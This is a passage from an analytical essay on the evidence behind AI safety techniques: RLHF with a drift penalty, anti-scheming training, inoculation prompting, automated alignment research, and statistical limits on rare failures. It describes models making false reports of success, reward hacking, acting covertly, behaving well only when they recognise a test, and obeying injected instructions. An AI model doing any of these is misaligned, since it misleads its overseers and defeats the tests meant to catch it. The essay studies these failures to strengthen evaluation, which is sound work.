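A habit that works becomes more useful when someone writes it down as a rule with a stated scope, a margin for error and a procedure for revising it.

The scope of a rule is the set of conditions in which people may rely on it. An experienced engineer may know the scope without having put it into words, but a newcomer who inherits only the habit does not. Durand's tables covered particular blade shapes, and a designer could see whether a proposed propeller was among them. For a pitch ratio of 0.8, the tests at 0.7 and 0.9 were a reasonable guide, as long as performance changed smoothly in between.

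Engineers often express the margin as a factor of safety, which is the load that would break a part divided by the load the designer allows. If a steel rod breaks at 60 kilonewtons and the designer never lets it carry more than 20, the factor is 3. The spare strength covers weak batches of steel, unexpected loads and mistakes in the calculation. Engineers usually require a larger factor when they know less about the materials and loads. American rules for airliners generally require a factor of only 1.5 over the largest load expected in service, because extra weight is expensive and aircraft engineers know their materials and loads well.

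A factor of safety needs some theory behind it, because it depends on knowing what brings a part closer to failure. For the rod, that is mostly the load. For false reports, nobody knows what it is. The developer could test the model on tasks three times as long as any that customers will set, and call this a factor of 3. The longer tasks would provide a margin if length causes false reports, but not if the cause is a customer who pushes for good news. The 10,000 clean results do not help either, because a count of zero failures does not show how close the model came to failing.

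A procedure for revision states what evidence would change the rule and who must act on it. Durand hoped that tests on full-size propellers would yield correction factors for the model data, and the flight tests of 1924 were a step towards them. In other fields, the evidence has often come from accidents, as it did with boilers and bridges.

The developer could codify the fine-tuning method in the same way. The rule might allow the method for one named model, on tasks of the kinds and lengths tested, with the log switched on. It might require staff to check a sample of reports every week, withdraw the model if they find more than a set number of false ones, and repeat the whole test whenever anyone changes the model. This would be a much better rule than "the method works", but its scope could hardly extend beyond the test, because the developer has nothing like Durand's equation for extrapolating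 the results.

### If scientific laws are heuristics too

Koen's view of heuristics would make the distinction pointless. He counted equations as heuristics and held that engineers use science itself as a heuristic when it suits them. In his book he went further and claimed that everything is heuristic. Scientific laws fit his definition fairly well. They help solve problems, no finite number of observations can prove them, and they sometimes fail, as Newton's law of gravitation does when it gives a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. If laws are heuristics, a grounded rule is only one heuristic based on another, and someone who asks for an explanation before deployment is asking a developer who already has heuristics for more of them.

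Laws are fallible, as Koen says, but some are more useful than others beyond the conditions in which people have tested them. A designer could use the propeller measurements alone to estimate the performance of a three-foot propeller with a shape between those tested. The similarity rule extended the estimate to other diameters, speeds and air densities. A complete theory of the airflow, had one existed, would have covered shapes that nobody had carved. None of this knowledge is certain, and heuristics differ from explanations only in degree, by how much someone can work out from them about untested conditions.

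The derivation of Durand's equation also showed some of its limits. He knew which ratios he had dropped, and one of them was the ratio to the speed of sound. The blade tips of a nine-foot propeller turning 20 times a second travel at about half the speed of sound, while those of a twelve-foot propeller turning 30 times a second travel at about the speed of sound. A designer who had read the derivation, unlike one who had only the tables, would know not to trust the simplified rule for the larger propeller, even without tests at that speed.

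The weakness of this reply is that an account can cover many untested conditions and be wrong about all of them. Astrology, for example, can be applied to any situation. An account should be judged by how many of its predictions later tests confirm, so an ambitious explanation needs more testing than a modest rule.

We also can't always rank two pieces of knowledge on a single scale. The similarity rule was a good guide to new propeller sizes but didn't help with new shapes. An engineer who knew the rule and one who knew a great deal about blade shapes at a single size would have different strengths, and which of them knew more would depend on the propeller someone wanted built. Similarly, the value of the clean reports depends on how customers will use the model. If every customer sets tasks like those in the test, the developer may need to know very little beyond the record. But if some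 will run the model without a log, the log experiment is more useful than another 10,000 tasks of the old kind.

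## What today's AI safety techniques rest on

Most techniques for making language models safer combine a part derived from theory with several parts found by trial and error. The proportions vary a lot between techniques.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Evaluators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

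The reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a person will choose A over B is 50 per cent if their scores are equal and 88 per cent if A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

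In the last stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can go wrong because the reward model makes mistakes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes how a language model can drift into text that the reward model scores highly but that is poor or unnatural. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The training maximises the average of

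r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The model in training gives the answer a probability of π(y|x), and the starting model gives it π_ref(y|x). If training has made an answer more likely, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is positive, and the penalty lowers the answer's score. The average of this logarithm is called the KL divergence, and β sets its weight. *Safe RLHF* (2023) follows a procedure that applies the penalty at every token but adds the reward model's score only at the last one.

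Once developers have chosen this objective, mathematics determines which model would be best at it. That model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose a model has skipped a check. The starting model reports this truthfully 90 per cent of the time and falsely reports that the check passed the other 10 per cent. The evaluators cannot see what the model did and they like good news, so the reward model scores the false report 2 points higher than the true one. The formula multiplies the odds of a false report by e^(2/β). The optimal model therefore reports falsely about 15 per cent of the time when β is 4, 45 per cent when β is 1, and 86 per cent when β is 0.5. The theory thus explains quite precisely how RLHF could make a model less honest.

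*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a result by Korbak and co-workers that interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, the standard way of revising a belief in the light of evidence. The starting model corresponds to the initial belief and the reward to the evidence. Theory has also produced a new technique called direct preference optimisation, explained in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). The formula can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can train directly on people's choices without a reward model.

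These derivations need assumptions about people. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) assumes that a true reward function exists, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and, for its main analysis, that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. Real evaluators can easily violate the Bradley–Terry model. If three of them rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

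Theory also does not determine the value of β. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* treats the penalty as optional and leaves its strength to the developer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, developers usually measure drift from the instruction-tuned model but sometimes from a later checkpoint, and they often approximate the divergence rather than calculate it exactly.

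The evidence that the penalty prevents reward hacking is weaker than the penalty's popularity suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments by Gao and co-workers in which models trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model for the same amount of drift, but did no better on the true reward. Stopping training earlier might have worked as well. The penalty's effect on the ideal solution is the best-explained part of RLHF, but whether it improves a real model still has to be tested by experiment.

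### Training against scheming

A harder case is a model that hides what it is doing. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied a way to train models not to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue goals that the developer does not share. They wrote a specification that prohibits scheming and trained models to reason about that specification. After the training, the models took covert actions, such as breaking a rule and concealing it, less often.

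The training may have made the models less inclined to act covertly, or it may have made them better at recognising tests or more careful when they recognised one. This is the problem of evaluation awareness, which *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) defines as the extent to which a model's outputs are sensitive to cues that someone is evaluating it. The paper warns that a model can pass a safety test through "performative compliance".

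A little algebra shows why the fall in covert actions cannot settle the matter. Let p be the share of test tasks that the model recognises as tests, and let b be its rate of covert action on the tasks it does not recognise. If it never acts covertly when it recognises a test, the measured rate is

r = (1 − p)·b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training a model recognises 20 per cent of tests (p), acts covertly in 12.5 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise (b), and never acts covertly in those it does. Its overall rate of covert action in tests (r) is then 10 per cent. After training, r is 1 per cent. The training may have left p unchanged and cut b to 1.25 per cent, or left b unchanged and raised p to 92 per cent. Many mixtures also fit, such as p at 60 per cent and b at 2.5 per cent. In real use, where the model sees no signs of a test, it would act covertly on about 12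 tasks in 1,000 if the training had only reduced b, and on 125 if it had only raised p. More tests of the same kind would measure r more accurately but leave p and b as uncertain as before.

The 10,000 clean reports have the same weakness. They could have come from a model that never reports falsely, or from one that does so only when there is no sign of a test.

Separating p from b requires changing the cues without changing the task, for example by removing details that make a scenario look artificial. If covert actions then become more common, recognition caused at least part of the improvement. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it is difficult to do cleanly because nobody has a complete list of the cues.

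Researchers can also look for signs in a model's writing that it recognizes a test. Britain's AI Security Institute did this with a preview of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). The model occasionally expressed suspicion that it was in a safety evaluation but rarely expressed certainty. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it, so counting its remarks gives at best a lower limit on p.

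### Inoculation prompting

A model often learns something from its training data that the developer did not want. For example, programming answers may include tricks that pass the visible tests without solving the problem, and a model trained on these answers learns the tricks along with the programming. With inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the answers but adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trick, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and omits the instruction when people use the model. The model cheats less than one trained on the same answers without the instruction.

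Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the trained model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. They also tried the technique on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, misbehaves much more widely. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this for three sets of training data.

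A separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the technique on cheating in code, misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, flattery in arithmetic and abuse in online arguments. In one programming experiment, every training answer was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

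The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. When a model gives the next token in the training data a probability of p, the training step pushes up its score for that token in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1 per cent, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 95 per cent, the push is only 0.05, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result with the mathematics of RLHF. If the training signal favours cheating answers by a factor of 20, and the instruction alone makes them 10 times as likely, training has to supply only the remaining factor of 2.

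Wichers and colleagues turned this into an equation. Let T₀ be how strongly the untrained model shows a trait when it has the instruction, and T* how strongly the training answers show it. The trait then changes, on ordinary prompts without the instruction, by

k(T* − T₀)

The number k measures how well learning with the instruction carries over to prompts without it. Suppose T* is 100, k is 0.8 and the trait starts at 10 on ordinary prompts. An instruction that raises the trait to 40 lets it grow by 48 points on ordinary prompts, to 58. An instruction that raises it to 95 lets it grow by only 4, to 14. Instructions that bring out good traits limit their growth too, so the developer needs an instruction that brings out the bad behaviour without affecting the good behaviour.

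Several experiments support this account. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo instruction that closely resembled a working one but did not mention that the code contained errors. The placebo did not prevent emergent misalignment. They also trained a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob", and the phrase then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it does not mention any language. In the corresponding experiment with "You are Alice" and capital letters, the inoculation worked only weakly, for no known reason.

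Wichers and colleagues ran a more demanding test, fine-tuning a small OpenAI model on answers that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model learned almost none of it but still learned most of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait. The equation explains this failure, because asking the untrained model for playful answers also makes it more empathetic. In 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1. However, the same small model graded the answers, so the measurements are not fully independent.

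The equation fits other results less well. It implies that instructions that bring out more of the bad behaviour before training should inoculate better, and in four settings they did, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But in the programming experiment with Qwen 2, an open model, none of the instructions brought out any cheating before training, and they still worked. The equation allows this only if k was small, so that whatever the model learned under an instruction stayed tied to that instruction. Unless k differs between instructions, unrelated instructions should then have worked too, but they did much worse.

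Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this kind of tying is common. A model that always sees the same instruction during training may learn to show its new traits only when that instruction is present, whatever it means. When they tested this by rewording the instruction from one example to the next, the good traits carried over better to ordinary prompts, but so did the bad ones. Some of the technique's apparent success therefore came from the fixed wording. The placebo result suggests that meaning also matters, and nobody has established how much each contributes.

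Some researchers instead thought that the instruction works by telling the model cheating is allowed, so that it does not come to see itself as bad. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief even under hostile questioning, but the training did not protect it against emergent misalignment, whereas inoculation prompts did. This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, though a belief acquired from documents may differ from one supplied by a prompt.

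Tying traits to prompts can also hide bad behaviour from standard tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models that looked fine in these tests misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already seen that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out bad behaviour in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem when they diluted bad training data with good. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90 per cent insecure code gave bad answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the standard test, but 25 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

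Researchers have since begun to predict which prompts will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of it if the prompt produces internal activity in the network similar to what the inoculation instruction produces. A developer could use this similarity to choose test prompts more efficiently than by guessing.

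The explanation is incomplete but already useful. It lets a developer screen instructions before training, anticipate the loss of a good trait that tends to accompany the bad one, and look for failures among prompts that resemble the training instruction. Nobody can yet say why changing "Behave" to "Respond" matters so much. Suppressing a bad behaviour may also not produce the good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim in a rebuilt version of the arithmetic test. Even without a full explanation, Anthropic has already used inoculation prompting in training its production models, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

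### An automated search for fixes

AI systems can now find new heuristics much faster than people can explain them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper on it. Another AI system checked the code, and the agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

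For each benchmark, or standard test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The program took the geometric mean of these gains across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly loose. Instruction-following fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every drop was small enough to pass.

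The best methods performed reasonably well on unseen tests. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents difficult conversations and another judges how the model behaves. The methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison, including on models up to 4.7 times as large. The Petri result is more convincing because the researchers had used the unseen benchmarks to choose among the leading methods.

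Several benchmarks were needed because a method could do well on one and poorly on others that tested for the same failure. When the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap and widened it by 11.9 per cent, respectively. Above a certain point, higher scores also stopped being informative. For deception, where 10 is the worst Petri score, the untrained model scored 7.5, a middling method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Chen and colleagues offer three possible reasons and say they have not run the experiments needed to distinguish between them.

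The researchers know only a little about why the methods worked. For flattery, they repeated the search while restricting which training methods the agents could use. Agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning on examples closed 4.5 per cent of the gap, even though they could choose any data. When the researchers also allowed a term in the training objective that trains the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7 per cent. With no restrictions, it was 26.4 per cent. Because the researchers varied the methods directly, this suggests that the training objective mattered more than the data. But they ran each version only once, for one failure in one model, and the experiment does not show what the extra term changed inside the network.

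Each agent had to write down its reasoning before it saw the score, which at least prevented it from inventing a reason afterwards. One method for deception used pairs of prompts that were identical except that a planted statement was true in one and false in the other. The agent argued that this would force the model to respond to the truth of the statement. A good score does not confirm this, because the model might have picked up some other difference between the planted statements. To test the argument, someone would have to remove the pairing or plant false statements of an unfamiliar kind.

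In a larger version of the experiment, the researchers ruled out some rival explanations in advance. A model can look safer by refusing everything, so they rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring method for one model reached 48.02 but failed this check, and the best one that passed scored 21.61. They also rejected methods that made the model say more often that it was being tested. This removes the most obvious form of evaluation awareness, but it would miss a model that recognised the test without saying so.

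*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to failures that existing tests can measure. They collected 1,601 proposed methods, and each agent costs them about $4 an hour in computing. Explaining even one of these methods would probably take more work than finding it did.

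Some techniques start from a proof instead, such as certified robustness, which guarantees that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. The techniques above rely much more on experiment. The table lists them roughly by how much researchers can explain, with the invented method last.

| Technique | What people have measured | What they can explain | What they cannot explain |
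|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a drift penalty | In Gao's experiments, the penalty brought no extra true reward | The ideal solution for a given reward and β | Which β to use, and how a real model behaves on new prompts |
| Inoculation prompting | Less unwanted behaviour in many settings, with relapses on similar prompts | Why asking for a behaviour reduces what training adds, and which good traits may suffer | Why small changes of wording matter, and how much is due to fixed wording |
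| Automated fixes | Gains on unseen benchmarks for all ten failures, and in most audits | For flattery, which ingredient mattered most | What the ingredient changes in the model |
| Anti-scheming training | Fewer covert actions in tests | How either better behaviour or better recognition of tests could produce the fall | How much of the fall would remain in real use |
| The invented fine-tuning method | No false reports in 10,000 test tasks | Nothing yet | Why it works and where it stops working |

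## What a record of good results can support

The developer of the hypothetical fine-tuning method has 10,000 clean reports but no explanation for them. If the test tasks were a random sample of the tasks that customers will set, this record supports a definite claim about how often the model might fail.

### Three divided by n

Suppose the model reports falsely on a share p of customers' tasks, and the developer draws n test tasks at random from the same population. The chance that one task goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have produced the record less than 5 per cent of the time. The remaining values satisfy

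(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≥ ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

p ≤ 3/n (approximately)

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication cannot rule out a risk of 3 per cent.

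For the 10,000 clean reports, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000. If customers give the model 100 million tasks a day, the record does not rule out 30,000 false reports a day, though the true number may be far lower. For a model with a rate of one in a million, or 100 false reports a day, a test of this size would come out clean 99 per cent of the time. For a model with a rate of one in 10,000, or 10,000 false reports a day, it would still come out clean 37 per cent of the time, so the developer cannot confidently tell the two models apart.

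Lowering the limit to one false report a day would take 300 million clean tasks. The developer might be able to afford the computing, but somebody also has to check whether each report is true. At one minute each, the checks would occupy about 2,500 people for a year.

The limit also covers untested tasks, contrary to critics who say that tests show nothing about tasks outside the test. But it does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3 in 10,000. To calculate that chance, the developer needs a prior, which is a judgement of how likely each possible rate was before the test.

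### Ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 show what testing can establish about software that must almost never fail. Aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not absurd.

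Their calculation assumes that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t₀ hours without failing is then e^(−λt₀). Suppose an engineer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of λ as equally credible. After t₀ clean hours, Bayes' theorem makes the credibility of each λ proportional to e^(−λt₀), and multiplying by t₀ makes the total equal 1. The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over these possible rates:

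∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity

If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t₀ hours without failing is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, for example, it has even odds of running for another 1,000. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

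The result for tasks is almost identical. With a uniform prior on p between 0 and 1, the chance that the next m tasks go well after n clean ones is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 10,000 clean reports, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean is almost exactly one half. At 100 million tasks a day, customers would set 10,000 tasks in under nine seconds.

Littlewood and Strigini call their uniform prior "rather unrealistic". Under the version for tasks, a failure rate between 50 and 51 per cent is as likely as one below 1 per cent. A developer who has seen similar models report honestly could reasonably start with a more favourable prior, but most of the confidence would then come from that prior. In one of their examples, an engineer wants to conclude after 1,000 hours without failure that a program has even odds of running for a million hours without failing. One prior that would justify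 this conclusion already gives the program a 46 per cent chance before the test begins.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA without using priors. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

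Repairing each fault as it appears does not help enough. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose engineers kept testing and repairing it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults turn up early, so later repairs remove rare ones and make less difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. A developer who keeps retraining a model until a test comes out clean should expect the same pattern.

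These results concern extreme requirements. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify a program's reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A customer who can tolerate one false report in 1,000 needs to see only 3,000 clean tasks, so 10,000 would be more than enough.

How long a safety record must be depends on how rare the harm is. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate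 to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind from RAND and two companies used a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, because Kalra and Paddock derived it from the same formula as the 3/n limit. They also found that a few million miles would be enough to assess injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. A fleet could therefore have convincing evidence about injuries but hardly any about deaths.

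### What the limit takes for granted

The 3/n limit depends on five assumptions:

- The test tasks are a random sample of real use.
- The trials are independent of one another.
- The system does not change after the test.
- The test measures what the developer says it measures.
- The system does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

For language models, all five are doubtful.

Developers rarely choose benchmark items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1 per cent used random sampling for any of their items. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 per cent relied entirely on easily available datasets. Convenient items can mislead. For example, mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's good score on those problems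 does not predict how it will do with larger numbers.

Suppose 1 per cent of customers' tasks are longer than any in the developer's test. The 10,000 clean reports put no limit on the failure rate for those tasks. If the model reported falsely on all of them, it would make a million false reports a day, and the test would still have come out clean. People who build safety benchmarks know about this problem. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found a gap between the benchmarks' intended purpose and their usefulness for evaluating deployed systems. Five interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but it is informative that these benchmark developers were unsure how to fix it.

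Test results are not independent when the tasks resemble one another. If the developer made the 10,000 tasks by filling in 200 templates, and all tasks from one template tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides about as much evidence as 200 independent trials. The limit then rises from 0.03 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

Developers who combine safeguards also need the safeguards to fail independently. Suppose a monitor misses one false report in 1,000. Multiplying this by the limit of 3 in 10,000 gives 3 undetected false reports in 10 million, but only if the monitor is no worse than usual on the tasks that the model gets wrong. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain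 that programs written separately can fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them.

A model's behaviour can change after the test because the developer retrains it, gives it a new tool or rewrites its standing instructions. Even a small difference in a prompt can matter, as it did for the model that misbehaved when Dubiński and colleagues asked for answers formatted as code. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even a repair can make a program worse, by any amount, and the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

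A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and ranked the models on each. Two benchmarks that measure the same trait should rank the models in a similar order, but the rankings from safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept often agreed only weakly. Two benchmarks may define a concept such as bias in different but reasonable ways, so weak agreement does not prove that either is invalid. Still, customers probably learn less from a developer's good score for "bias" than they think.

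The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks. The score may therefore measure reasoning, yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. A test for false reports could have a similar flaw if it mainly measured how well a model keeps track of its own work. A model with a perfect score might then still report falsely when a customer pushes for good news.

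The people or programs that check the reports also make mistakes. If they miss half of the false reports, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence further, as it did in the anti-scheming study. Suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of the tasks as tests and always reports truthfully on those. Only the other 1,000 tasks provide evidence about real use, so the limit on the rate of false reports is 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 a day. If the model recognises every test, the record sets no limit on the rate in real use.

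Defences that passed fixed tests have often failed against opponents who adapt. Limits on the failure rate estimated from random samples do not apply to such opponents, because they choose their inputs to defeat the defence. Someone who has found a failing input can use it every time, so a failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against them.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

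A language model's output probabilities can show how close it came to failing, even when a test records no failures. For a fixed question, the model gives every possible answer some probability. A developer can calculate the probability of a particular bad answer that never appeared in the test by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict the worst result in a large deployment from a small test. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert it into a score

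ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the highest scores from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern named after Emil Gumbel, for which, at high scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In a deployment of n queries, the worst query should be roughly the one whose score only a share 1/n of queries exceed. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives

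−log p = C·n^(−k)

where C and k come from the fitted line.

Suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent halved, from −8 to −4, when the number of queries grew tenfold. If the pattern continues, the probability will be 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and one in ten for the worst in 100,000. The developer would probably have seen no failures among the first 1,000 queries, but could still have predicted that a deployment of 100,000 would contain a dangerous query.

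Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write the queries, used small sets to forecast results for larger ones, and checked the forecasts against the larger sets. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 72 per cent across tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000.

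The average error over this wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most forecasts were useful, but a developer could not tell in advance which ones would be badly wrong. Underestimating risk is worse for safety than overestimating it, and the method underestimated risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

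The method assumes, without any theory of why a model fails, that the straight line continues beyond the data and that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Its forecasts of false reports could easily be wrong. Suppose vague instructions slightly raise the probability of a false report in many tasks, while a damaged log, which occurs in one task in 100,000, makes a false report almost certain. A test of 1,000 tasks would probably include no damaged logs, so the ten highest scores would all come from vague instructions. The forecast might be accurate for vague instructions but would miss the more serious failure.

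Butler and Finelli had made a similar objection to models that predict how software improves as engineers repair it. Such a model may fit moderate failure rates well, but checking it at extremely low rates would require the testing it was supposed to replace. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. A developer who goes from 10,000 test tasks to 100 million uses a day would exceed that range on the first day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, which is plausible but not yet shown.

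Other researchers estimate rare events without extrapolating so far. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 10 per cent of the time and the original gives it 0.01 per cent of the time, each such answer from the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas the original model would probably have produced no harmful answers in that many attempts. But the method estimates the risk for one chosen query, so the developer still has to know which queries matter.

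*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates in steps how likely a severe event is. If one prompt in ten passes a first level of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for four levels, the probability of the final event is one in 10,000. The paper tests this method on 12 models that could be led to use excessive computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between collections of prompts, so an estimate for one model is a poor guide to another.

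### A standard for heuristics

Any codified heuristic needs a scope, a margin and a procedure for revision. When nobody can explain why it works, the developer should also publish an upper limit on its failure rate within that scope, have another team replicate the results, monitor the model in use and say in advance what would require new tests.

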